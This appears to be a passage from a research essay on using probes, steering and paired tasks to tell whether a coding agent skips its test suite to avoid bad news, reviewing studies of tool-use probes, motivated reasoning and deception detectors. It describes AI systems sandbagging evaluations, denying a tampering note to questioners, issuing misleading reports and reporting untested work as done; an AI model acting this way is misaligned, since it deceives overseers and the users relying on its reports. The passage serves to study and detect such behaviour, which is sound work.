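A probe for whether a tool is needed might still be useful as a warning system. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested one on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, using recorded multi-step tasks. Of 343 steps where the model should have called a tool but didn't, the probe flagged about three quarters. In a separate test, it flagged 74% of all steps that required a tool, so it seems to work about equally well whether or not the model makes the call, as a probe that measures need rather than the decision should.

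But Tatsat and Shater took their labels from the dataset's correct next action, which is the same for every model. The features that mattered most to the probe included ones for numbers and for legal or formal language, so it may have learned only which kinds of requests tend to require a tool. They also found that removing some of these features changed the probe's output. As they point out, this is evidence about the probe and doesn't show that the features control the model's own decision.

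### The knowing-doing gap

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, probed the same models for both the need for a tool and the decision to use one. They gave four small open-weight models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Each model tried every question ten times without tools. If it failed at least once, they labeled the tool as necessary for that model and question.

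Cheng and colleagues then gave the models a calculator for the arithmetic or a search tool for the factual questions, and recorded whether the models used it. They counted a mismatch when a model skipped a necessary call or made an unnecessary one. Mismatches occurred on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions.

Those totals combine underuse with overuse, and only underuse resembles a declined check. The counts also make it possible to work out how often each model called the tool when it was necessary and when it wasn't:

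| Model | Arithmetic: mismatches | Calls if necessary | Calls if unnecessary | TruthfulQA: mismatches | Calls if necessary | Calls if unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 76% | 45% | 31.1% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 30% | 15% | 41.8% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 26% | 14% | 30.8% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.0% | 25% | 31% | 32.8% | 26% | 17% |

Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic were unnecessary calls. Llama-3.2-3B skipped the calculator on 75% of the problems labeled as needing it.

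The label is strict, however. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Some skipped calls may therefore have been reasonable choices by a model that was usually right.

Cheng and colleagues next trained two linear probes on the activations, a need probe to predict whether the tool was necessary and an action probe to predict whether the model would call it. They scored both probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The action probe scored above 0.4 at many tokens and layers in nearly every model. The need probe passed 0.4 at many tokens and layers on arithmetic but at far fewer on TruthfulQA.

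They then compared the two probes' weights, w₁ for need and w₂ for action, using cosine similarity:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. On arithmetic, the Qwen models' directions were moderately similar in some middle layers. Their similarity was close to zero in the late layers at the last token, where the model computes its next-token prediction. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, showed the same pattern, with last-layer similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

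Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions through two models. In most of the mismatches, the need probe agreed with the label but the model's action didn't. Many of these cases had a probe score near 0 or 1, so they weren't borderline readings. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap" because they interpret it as the model recognizing that it needs the tool but not calling it.

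In a final test, they forced the model to start a tool call when the need probe indicated that a tool was necessary, and blocked tool calls when it didn't. Mismatches on new questions fell by 35% to 77%. The last column below adds a comparison they don't make, the approximate mismatch rate if the model had never used the tool.

| Model and questions | Mismatches before | After following the probe | If it never called |
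|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | about 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | about 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | about 28% |

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. The probe's contribution is clearer for Llama-3.1-8B, which often skipped calls it needed.

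### Did the models know?

The results show that a probe can predict when a model needs the tool better than the model's own choices do. It is less certain that the models knew they needed it. Cheng and colleagues call the need probe's reading "cognition", but they trained the probe on whether the model actually failed, which is another true-result label.

Tracing the mismatches doesn't settle this, because an accurate probe guarantees much of the result. When calls follow the probe exactly, the mismatch rate is the probe's own error rate. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the probe was wrong on 9.4% of new problems and the model's choices were wrong on 41.6%, so on at least 32% of all problems the probe must have been right and the model's choice wrong. An equally accurate rule based only on the length of the numbers would produce the same apparent gap, even though it would not reflect any knowledge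 inside the model.

Such a rule might do well on these problems, which range from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to detect in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the expression. A text-only baseline would show how much the activations add.

The models' own answers offer little support for the claim that they knew whether they needed a tool. When Cheng and colleagues first asked whether a tool was necessary, the answers on arithmetic correlated only weakly with the labels (0.07 to 0.23), and Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question. Models may be bad at reporting what they know, as the researchers argue, but the probe may also have detected the problem's difficulty without the model having any belief about its own ability.

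The near-zero cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. Their similarity typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so chance alone would produce differences of around 0.011. The reported values of −0.018 and 0.026 aren't much further from zero.

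The similarity between the need and action probes would be close to chance if need and action were unrelated, but noise in the probes would also make it low. Suppose that need and action shared a single direction, and that each probe's weights had a similarity of 0.3 with it because the rest was independent noise. The probes' similarity to each other would be only about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Noise is a concern for TruthfulQA, where the researchers fit thousands of weights with fewer than 600 training questions. They could check for it by training two need probes on separate halves of the data. If those two probes were also nearly orthogonal, the low similarity between the need and action probes would be little evidence that need and action are unrelated.

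Orthogonal probes can give identical scores. If two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first has weights (1, 0) and a probe that reads only the second has weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, but their scores match on every run. Researchers should compare the probes' scores as well as their weights to find out whether need and action are related in practice.

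The models' behavior suggests a weak link between needing the tool and calling it. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, the model called the tool more often when the tool was necessary. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic. Need might affect the decision to call the tool, or both might depend on something else, such as the length of the problem.

Steering could help decide between these possibilities. Cheng and colleagues steered two models along the action direction in cases where the models had wrongly called or skipped a tool. This produced 66% to 100% of the missing calls and prevented 94% to 100% of the unnecessary ones, so the action direction influences the decision. They did not steer along the need direction, because no output directly shows whether a model represents a tool as necessary. But the test would only require counting tool calls. If steering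 toward "necessary" made the model call the tool more often, that would show that the need signal affects the decision.

### How a request can suppress a call

A newer study, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), traces the decision itself in more detail. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning turned off. They created pairs of coding prompts that differed by one verb, and kept those where the verb determined whether the model used a tool. For example, the model would call the tool when asked to "write" a function but reply in text when asked to "discuss" it.

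To find where the decision appears, they copied activations from the "write" runs into the "discuss" runs, a technique called activation patching. Copying the 24th-layer activations at the prompt's last token made the model call the tool in every test. They then averaged the difference between the two kinds of run at this point to get a direction they call the tool-call vector. Adding it to the activations on "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it on "write" prompts stopped every call.

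The same vector worked outside these prompts, though less reliably. In long customer-support conversations with 16 to 43 available tools, adding it produced a tool call in 70% of the cases where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. These conversations are closer to the coding agent's situation because the model had already taken many steps and made earlier calls.

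Gong and colleagues found that the verb in a request affected tool use mainly by suppressing it. The standing instructions in an agent's prompt, particularly the template for formatting a call, already gave the model a strong tendency to call tools. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with neutral wording and 0.004 with wording such as "discuss". Verbs like "discuss" activated internal features that pushed against the tool-call vector, while verbs such as "write" mostly left the existing tendency in place.

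The researchers labelled one group of these features "non-necessity" because they seem to indicate that the request doesn't require a tool. When the researchers removed the contribution of five suppressing features from a set of 655,360, the model called the tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts, compared with none before. Those five features therefore affect the decision, although most of the suppression must come from elsewhere. In six other models, too, one kind of verb suppressed tool calls more than the other kind promoted them.

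Gong and colleagues caution that their account of how the vector forms comes from selected coding prompts with fixed standing instructions. It also concerns the start of a call, not whether the call is correct or useful. Still, it explains how the wording of a request could lead an agent to skip a check. If a user asks the coding agent to explain a fix, the agent might not run the tests, regardless of what it expects them to show.

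### Skipping a check without a motive

Together, these studies make another explanation for the coding agent's behavior plausible. Its activations may encode that the patch needs testing, or even that the suite will probably fail, without this information affecting whether the agent runs the suite. Habit or the user's phrasing of the task would then lead the agent to report the work as done. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have a motive for avoiding the result.

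Of the five explanations for a skipped check, disconnection falls under indifference, because the agent's expectation plays no part in its choice. It is particularly easy to mistake for willful blindness, because the expectation probe would show a suspicion and the transcript would show a skipped suite followed by a confident report. Some SEAM agents wrote down a danger and confirmed the booking anyway, so even a problem that a model has put into words may not stop it.

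The evidence for disconnection is indirect. The studies of need don't show that the models believed they needed a tool, and none of them measured what a model expected a check to return. A suspicion of bad news is also different from a signal that a calculator would help, and it might affect the decision even if the signal for need doesn't. These studies therefore don't establish disconnection in coding agents, though researchers still have to rule it out as an alternative.

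Before they can do that, researchers need to show that their two probes really measure different things. They could copy the coding agent's run just before its next action and change either its decision or its expectation:

| Change to the copied run | Expectation probe's score for a failure | Action probe's score for running the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to run the suite before reporting | Stays the same | Rises |
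| Add an instruction to report immediately without running anything | Stays the same | Falls |
| Replace a sound patch with one that has an obvious bug | Rises | Depends on the agent |

If the instruction to run the suite also raised the expectation probe's score, that probe might be detecting the decision to check. Alternatively, the instruction might have made the agent suspicious, which a new forecast would show.

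That forecast should again come from a separate copy, because asking can change the decision. When Cheng and colleagues first asked Qwen3-8B whether it needed a tool and then let it answer, it changed its decision about using the calculator on 49% of arithmetic problems. An agent that has just predicted a failure may well run a test suite it would otherwise have skipped.

The layer and token that the expectation probe reads also matter. The action signal was strongest in late layers and near the last token, so reading a middle layer at a slightly earlier token may reduce the overlap. Some overlap will remain, because Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the decision before the model had written anything.

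The tool-call vector could then help show whether a suspicion affects the decision to check. Researchers could compare two copies of a run that differ only in whether the agent expects a pass or a failure, and measure how far their activations lie along the vector. If expecting a failure moved the activations away from a call, the suspicion would be suppressing the check. If it made no difference, the suspicion would more likely be disconnected from the decision, although it could still affect the decision in a way the vector doesn't capture. Gong and colleagues varied the wording of requests, not what the model expected the tool to return, so their results don't show which would happen.

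## Testing whether an unwelcome expectation caused the skipped check

A suspicion could lead the coding agent to skip a check because the agent wants to avoid bad news, or for another reason, such as a trained habit of avoiding commands that print errors. Willful blindness requires the first motive. To test for it, researchers have to vary whether a failure is unwelcome and see whether the agent's choices change.

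### Making a failure the welcome answer

Researchers could give the agent two tasks in which the same test result has opposite consequences. In the repair task, the user wants a working patch, and the agent cannot close the task if the test suite fails. In the bug-report task, the user wants code that reproduces a fault, and the agent can close the task only if the suite fails. Both tasks use the same code, suite and command for running it, and the agent gives up nothing by running the suite. In each task, the agent expects a failure in half of the runs and a pass in the other half. Researchers confirm these expectations by asking copies of the agent for forecasts.

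An agent that avoids unwelcome answers should skip the suite more often when it expects a failure in the repair task, and more often when it expects a pass in the bug-report task. The pattern reverses between the tasks, so this can be called a reversal test. The skip rates below are invented to show what different causes would produce:

| Cause of skipping | Repair, expects failure | Repair, expects pass | Bug report, expects failure | Bug report, expects pass |
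|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an unwelcome answer | 60% | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Indifference | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Confidence, if the agent is surer of passes | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Dislike of failure messages | 60% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| Checking where a problem is likeliest | 25% | 60% | 60% | 25% |

If a, b, c and d are the four rates from left to right, a single score summarizes the reversal:

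R = ½[(a − b) + (d − c)]

The measure is the average increase in skipping when the agent expects the unwelcome answer. Avoidance gives an increase of 35 points, while indifference, confidence and dislike of failure messages all give 0. The repair task alone couldn't distinguish avoidance from dislike of failure messages, because both produce skip rates of 60% and 25% there.

The last row describes a diligent agent, which scores −35 because it has more reason to check when it expects a problem it could fix. Since diligence lowers the score and avoidance raises it, an agent with some of each could score close to 0. A positive score is good evidence of avoidance, but a score of 0 doesn't rule it out.

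Plotting how often the agent skips the check against its predicted chance of failure can help researchers distinguish confidence from avoidance. An agent that skips because it already feels sure should skip most when its prediction is close to 0% or 100%. For example, it might skip in 70% of runs when it predicts a 2% or 98% chance of failure, but in only 20% when it predicts 50%. That curve should look the same in both tasks. If the agent is avoiding an unwelcome result, the curve should be lopsided, with more skipping when it expects a failure in the repair task and when it expects a pass in the bug-report task.

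The hardest part of the design is making the two tasks comparable. If the agent writes its own code for each task, the code will differ. Researchers could insert the same finished code into both transcripts and change only the user's request, but the agent might then have a weaker expectation about code it didn't write. The request could also change the expectation. An agent that badly needs the code to pass might become more optimistic, and if it no longer suspects a failure, it has no bad news to avoid. Researchers should therefore compare the copies' forecasts between the two tasks as well as within each one.

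A positive score also doesn't show why the answer is unwelcome. In the repair task, a failure means more debugging, so the agent might be avoiding that work. This still counts as avoiding an unwelcome answer, but a version in which another agent fixes any failure would show whether the extra work is what makes the answer unwelcome. Tafveez's experiment made a similar distinction by removing the warning about cancellation but keeping the duty to address concerns.

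With rates like those in the first row, 50 runs for each of the four combinations would be plenty, because the score's standard error would be about 6.5 points. If the true rates were 45% and 40%, the score would be only 5 points, and researchers would need about 760 runs per combination for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need even more if many runs came from the same few tasks, since runs of the same task tend to be similar.

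### People who would rather not hear about losses

Research on people shows that an expectation and its influence on the wish to know can vary separately. Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, had participants invest in a simulated stock market. On each trial, they saw whether the market was rising or falling and rated how they expected their own portfolio to have done. They could then offer up to 99 pence either to see its value or to keep it hidden. They couldn't trade on the information, so it had no practical use.

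In an earlier brain-imaging study from the same laboratory, participants doing this task were more likely to pay for information when the market was rising and more likely to pay to avoid it when the market was falling. Reward regions responded to the chance of learning about gains but not losses, while the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, responded to the chance of learning about either. Like a probe reading, these scans show only a correlation between internal activity and the choice to look.

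Vellani and colleagues gave half of the 232 participants in their analysis L-DOPA, a drug that enhances dopamine function, and gave the rest a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. In the placebo group, people valued the information about 1.9 pence more when the market was rising than when it was falling. In the L-DOPA group, the difference was about 0.4 pence, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet Vellani and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how well people expected their portfolios to have done.

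The drug therefore seems to have changed how much the prospect of bad news mattered to people without changing how strongly they expected it. Similarly, an intervention on the coding agent might leave its forecast of failure at 80% but stop it from avoiding the test suite. However, the effect on people was small in money terms, and the evidence for a difference between the groups was moderate (p = 0.032).

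The experiment also had no reversed condition. A rising market was always good news, so participants might have been more likely to look because the chart was rising rather than because they expected good news. Adding people who profit when prices fall would have tested this, as the bug-report task does for the coding agent.

### When a hint changes the answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for what they call motivated reasoning in three small open-weight language models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer written as if the model had given it, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. For every question, they made a separate prompt hinting at each option, including the wrong ones.

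They then sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

- A response was "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen something else without the hint.
- It was "aligned" if the model chose the hinted option both times.
- It was "resistant" if the model kept its original answer despite a hint at another option.

For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded responses whose written reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert". Their probes were nonlinear, so they could pick up patterns that a single weighted sum of the activations would miss. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, acted as a monitor: it read the prompt, reasoning and answer, and judged whether the first model would have answered differently without the hint.

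A probe applied after the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses better than the monitor did, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as the monitor. At that early point, it was harder to tell motivated responses from all the others, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82.

They also used probes to identify which option the hint had favored. On one set of questions with an expert's hint, a probe on a middle layer of Qwen identified the option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but in the middle its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. The reasoning never mentioned the hint. For the coding agent, a suspicion could similarly be hard to detect while the agent writes its report and easier to detect just before it decides what to do next.

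However, "motivated" here means little more than "influenced by the hint". A model that takes an expert's opinion as evidence and changes its answer counts as motivated, even if it has no preference between the answers. In people, motivated reasoning usually means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true. Nothing in the experiment made one option more welcome than another, apart from any tendency the models have to agree with experts or with their own earlier answers. The study is evidence of unacknowledged influence, which is one part of what researchers would need to show for the coding agent.

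The probes may have detected whether the hint was correct, rather than whether it influenced the model. The hint is usually correct in aligned responses, where it matches the answer the model would have given anyway, and usually wrong in motivated ones, where the model abandons its own answer to follow it. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and is equally likely to follow any hint that contradicts its answer. The hint would then be correct in 80% of aligned cases but only about 7% of motivated ones. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was correct would distinguish the two with an AUROC of about 0.87.

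The probes also had an advantage in the comparison with the monitor, GPT-5-nano, because the researchers trained the probes on labeled examples for each combination of model, question set and type of hint, while the monitor had only written instructions. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behavior, and suggest steering as a next step.

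Their paired prompts would still be useful for studying the coding agent. Researchers could take a run in which the agent skipped the suite, replace the repair task with the bug-report task, and see whether the agent now runs the suite. But a single pair is weak evidence of why the agent skipped it, because agents behave somewhat randomly. If the agent skips the suite 40% of the time regardless of the task, it will skip in the first version and check in the second in 24% of pairs (0.4 × 0.6). Labeling those runs "motivated" would train a probe on random variation. Researchers can avoid this by sampling each version many times and comparing how often the agent skips the suite.

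### Raising and lowering the suspicion

Steering along the expectation probe's direction could change the suspicion itself, toward "the suite will pass" or toward "the suite will fail", while the text stays the same. In the repair task, an agent that only moderately suspects a failure should respond differently depending on why it skips:

| Explanation | Push toward a pass | Push toward a failure |
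|---|---|---|
| Willful blindness | Runs the suite more often | Runs it less often, unless it becomes practically certain |
| Cost | No change, or runs it less because there is less to find | No change, or runs it more |
| Indifference | No change | No change |
| Confidence in a pass | Keeps skipping | Runs it more often, because it is no longer sure |
| Principled commitment | No change | No change |

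The row for confidence assumes the agent starts out expecting a pass. If the cause is willful blindness, the effects should reverse in the bug-report task, because a push toward failure there makes the expected answer more welcome.

A null result is informative only if the steering changed the expectation. To check this, researchers can steer a separate copy by the same amount and ask for its forecast. If the forecast rises from 40% to 80% and the skip rate stays the same, the agent's suspicion probably doesn't affect its decision. If the forecast doesn't change, they have learned nothing about motive.

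Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Earlier studies changed models' decisions by pushing along a direction for tool calls, and the expectation direction v may overlap with it. To remove the overlap, researchers can take a tool-call direction u of length 1 and steer with

v′ = v − (v·u)u

instead. This push no longer moves the activations along the tool-call direction at that layer. It can still affect the decision if later layers use the expectation to make it, which is the influence the test is looking for.

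### What happened when researchers steered an answer

Nobody seems to have steered a model's expectation about a check it could decline, but Cox and colleagues steered the yes-or-no answers that their probes had predicted. They took questions the model had originally answered correctly, added the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote, and counted how often the answer flipped.

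A conference abstract of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports that steering flips the answer in over 50% of cases. The full paper more cautiously describes this as happening "often", and the rates vary with the model, the task and the steering strength.

A flip rate of 50% isn't impressive by itself, because a model damaged by steering may just guess between two options, which also flips half of its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore compared each push along the answer direction with an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to it. The random pushes also flipped answers, and their effect generally leveled off at around 50%. Pushes along the answer direction were more effective on every task in all five main models. The gap was widest in the two largest, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random pushes had less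 effect on them.

This is fairly strong evidence that the direction is related to the answer, but it may not represent "my answer is yes". When the researchers translated the directions into words, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for questions about anachronisms. A direction trained on the coding agent's forecasts might similarly represent "broken code" in general. Pushing along it could make the agent more careful, or make it start rewriting the patch, without its expectation about the suite causing the change.

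The steered models often justified their new answers with unsound reasoning. In one example, a model correctly answered that a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was implausible. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

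The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning in a random sample of 200 flipped responses. It found false claims and an unsupported conclusion in 108 of them, false claims that did support the answer in 47, and true claims that didn't support it in 40. It classified the reasoning in the remaining five as sound, although sound reasoning shouldn't lead to a wrong answer. When it classified the same responses again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same, so the proportions are approximate.

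Steering results could be hard to interpret if the coding agent invents claims. Steering it toward expecting failure might lead it to write that it has found a bug, and it might then run the test suite in response to its own false statement. Researchers would have to read the steered transcripts and report separately the runs where the agent wrote nothing about a problem before deciding whether to run the suite.

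Cox and colleagues also found that stronger pushes produced more responses with no recognizable answer. This is a particular problem here because a damaged agent may be unable to write a valid tool call. If researchers count every run without a test as a skipped check, they will mistake damage from a push toward failure for willful blindness. The two-command design modeled on Larson and Capra's folders helps because a run then counts as a skip only if the agent successfully issues the command that doesn't show the results.

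Combining steering with the reversal test further protects against mistaking damage from steering for an effect of the expectation. Suppose a push toward failure raises skipping from 40% to 55% in the repair task and lowers it from 40% to 28% in the bug-report task, a gap of 27 points. If the push also damages the agent and adds 10 points of skipping to both tasks, the rates become 65% and 38%, but the gap is still 27 points. In practice the damage may not be equal, so both tasks should also be run with a random push.

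Another weakness of the answer-steering experiment is that the steering continued while the model stated its answer. As the researchers acknowledge, it may therefore have changed the final word without changing any earlier belief. With the coding agent, researchers could steer while it writes its last few sentences about the patch and stop before it chooses a command. If the steering still affected that choice, it would have to do so through what the model had already computed or written.

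Steering may also work less well on models trained to reason at length before answering, as most current coding agents do. In GPT-OSS 20B, one such model, steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes, even on the anachronism questions, where a probe still predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models depend more on what they write while reasoning. Researchers may therefore be able to detect a coding agent's suspicion with a probe but not change its behavior by steering. They would then have to rely more on changing the task.

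### Telling a scheming agent from a confused one

Researchers can learn a lot about a model's motives without access to its activations. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Aditya and Gerson consider a coding agent that has put a bug in the code used to monitor it. The agent may be scheming, or it may have misunderstood or made a mistake, and the right response depends on which. They recommend reading the model's reasoning for possible explanations, testing these by changing one feature of the situation at a time, and then checking whether methods that are unlikely to share the same errors agree.

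In one of their cases, DeepSeek R1 took a simple math test and found a note in which an earlier instance of itself explained that it had made the questions too easy in order to prevent an accurate assessment of the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterward whether it had noticed anything suspicious about the test, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs.

R1 might have been confused about whether the question covered the note. To test this, Aditya and Gerson changed the earlier instance's reason for tampering to fun. R1 then had little reason to hide the note, and it answered no in only one of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the note was relevant.

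They next tested whether R1 was acting out of concern about weapons. In a version where a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering for the same reason, denials fell to 7.4%. The concern about weapons hadn't changed, so it couldn't explain most of the original behavior. R1's reasoning suggested that it wanted to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier choice, a motive they might not have guessed. Greater trust in its own notes was an unlikely explanation, because R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

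They also repeatedly regenerated R1's reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier instance's identity. Denials fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so the sentences had some effect, but this drop of about 14 points is much smaller than the 40-point difference from changing who had tampered with the test. R1 may have been influenced by the shared identity in ways it didn't write down, which a probe could help detect.

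The coding agent needs its own control for confusion, because it may skip the test suite believing that an automated system will run it later, or that "done" means only that the patch is written. The control is a version of the task in which a failure would have no consequences. If the agent skips the suite just as often in that version, avoidance is a poor explanation for the skips. If it runs the suite almost every time, it clearly knows that the suite exists and how to use it.

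Their other main case shows how one motive can hide the effect of another. Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email, and found documents showing that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed the problem, for example by adding a warning for investors, in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35%, the largest effect of any single change. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden by itself reduced the rate only from 65% to 59%, but the same move reduced it from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose.

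A weak tendency to avoid bad news could go undetected in the same way. If the coding agent skips optional steps 95% of the time to finish sooner, expecting a failure can't raise that rate by much. Before running the reversal test, researchers would need to lower the rate to about 50%, perhaps by reminding the agent that the test suite is available.

Kimi's explanations were only partly reliable. When it had to justify its edits to the email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it disclosed, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the risk to investors lowered disclosure by only 11 points, about a third of the effect of removing the ethical content. When the researchers made it rank its motives instead of listing them, it most often put human rights first, which matched the experimental results better. Asking the coding agent to rank its reasons for skipping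 the suite might therefore be more useful than asking for an explanation, although an agent concealing its motive could still give a misleading ranking.

Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that when researchers edit the situation, it can be hard to tell what the edit changed. Telling the coding agent that a failure won't block the task may also suggest that the tests are unimportant, or that the user expects them to fail. With enough edits, researchers could probably find a version of the task in which the agent behaves well, and then attribute the original skips to whatever they had removed. They should choose the edits and write down what each explanation predicts before they see the results.

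An expectation probe can help show what an edit changed. If the researchers alter only the consequence of a failure, the probe's score and the copies' forecasts should stay about the same while the skip rate changes. If the forecasts change too, the edit has affected what the agent expects as well as how welcome the answer is, so the researchers can't attribute the difference in skipping to motive alone.

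## Judging a single skipped check from a probe reading

Tests for motive compare how often an agent skips a check across hundreds of runs. Someone investigating one broken patch has only one run, in which the coding agent skipped the test suite and reported the work as done. An expectation probe can still give a reading for that run. A score above a chosen threshold is a positive reading, which suggests that the agent suspected a failure. How likely that is depends partly on how common suspicion is among skipped checks, which the probe's AUROC doesn't take into account.

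Suppose an agent skipped the suite in 1,000 runs and suspected a failure in 100 of them, or 10%. The probe flags 80 of those 100. It also wrongly flags some of the other 900, and the share of the 900 that it flags is its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct positive readings | False positive readings | Chance that a positive reading is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 80/170, or 47% |
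| 1% | 80 | 9 | 80/89, or 90% |

At the higher rate, a positive reading is wrong more often than right, even though the probe is good by the usual standards. Its AUROC would be about 0.93 if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width.

The 10% figure for suspicion is invented, and the real figure may differ greatly between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a notice from an authority or a limit on queries. A language model then compared each agent's report with what the agent had done. Among the runs it could decide, it found misleading reports in none of Claude Opus 5's and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A misleading report isn't the same as a suspicion, but if suspicion varied as much, a positive reading would be more reliable for some models than for others. With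 a 1% false-positive rate, it would be correct 62% of the time if 2% of skips involved a suspicion, and 96% of the time if 25% did.

A positive reading is weaker evidence of willful blindness than of suspicion. Suppose the agent skipped the suite to avoid finding out in half of the runs where it suspected a failure. If the probe detects suspicion equally often in both halves, 40 of the 170 positive readings (24%) at the 10% false-positive rate come from willfully blind runs, as do 40 of the 89 (45%) at the 1% rate. Even a perfect expectation probe would raise this only to 50%, because it doesn't measure why the agent skipped the suite.

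Researchers can get some of that information by restarting the stored run just before the skip, as often as they like. Suppose the agent skips the suite in 70 of 100 replays, but in only 20 of 100 when an edited request makes a failure welcome, as in the reversal test. If the edit left the agent's expectation unchanged, about 50 of the 70 skips, or 71%, depended on the failure being unwelcome. That estimate is specific to this run, but it can't show whether the original skip belongs with the 50 or the other 20.

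### Setting the threshold

The false-positive rate depends on where researchers put the threshold and which runs they use to set it. For example, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

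To set such a threshold, researchers score, say, 1,000 responses they believe are honest and choose a value that only ten of them exceed. But the 1% rate then applies only to similar responses. Ordinary chat rarely mentions failing tests or broken code, while a coding agent's transcript is full of both, and a probe might respond to the topic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe sometimes responded to the topic of deception, and they considered its performance insufficient as a robust defense.

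A modest shift in scores can undo most of the benefit of a strict threshold. If chat scores follow a bell curve, 1% of them exceed a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If innocent coding runs score one standard deviation higher on average, 9% of them will exceed the same threshold. That would lower the chance that a positive reading is correct from 90% to 49% in the example above.

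Researchers should therefore set the probe's threshold for the coding agent using runs where the agent skipped the test suite and copies of it predicted a pass. They would need several hundred such runs. A probe with no false positives in 100 runs could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a false positive.

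A probe's results can also depend on how its threshold is calculated. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce the Apollo results and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scored each response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the response averages instead, the share of deceptive responses that the probe caught on a roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

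Catches and false positives also have to be counted in the same unit. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. But the researchers counted catches per run and false positives per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would wrongly flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, so the real figure may be lower, but the 1% still isn't an innocent agent's chance of being flagged during a run. The same problem would arise if researchers read the coding agent's activations at many tokens and kept the highest score.

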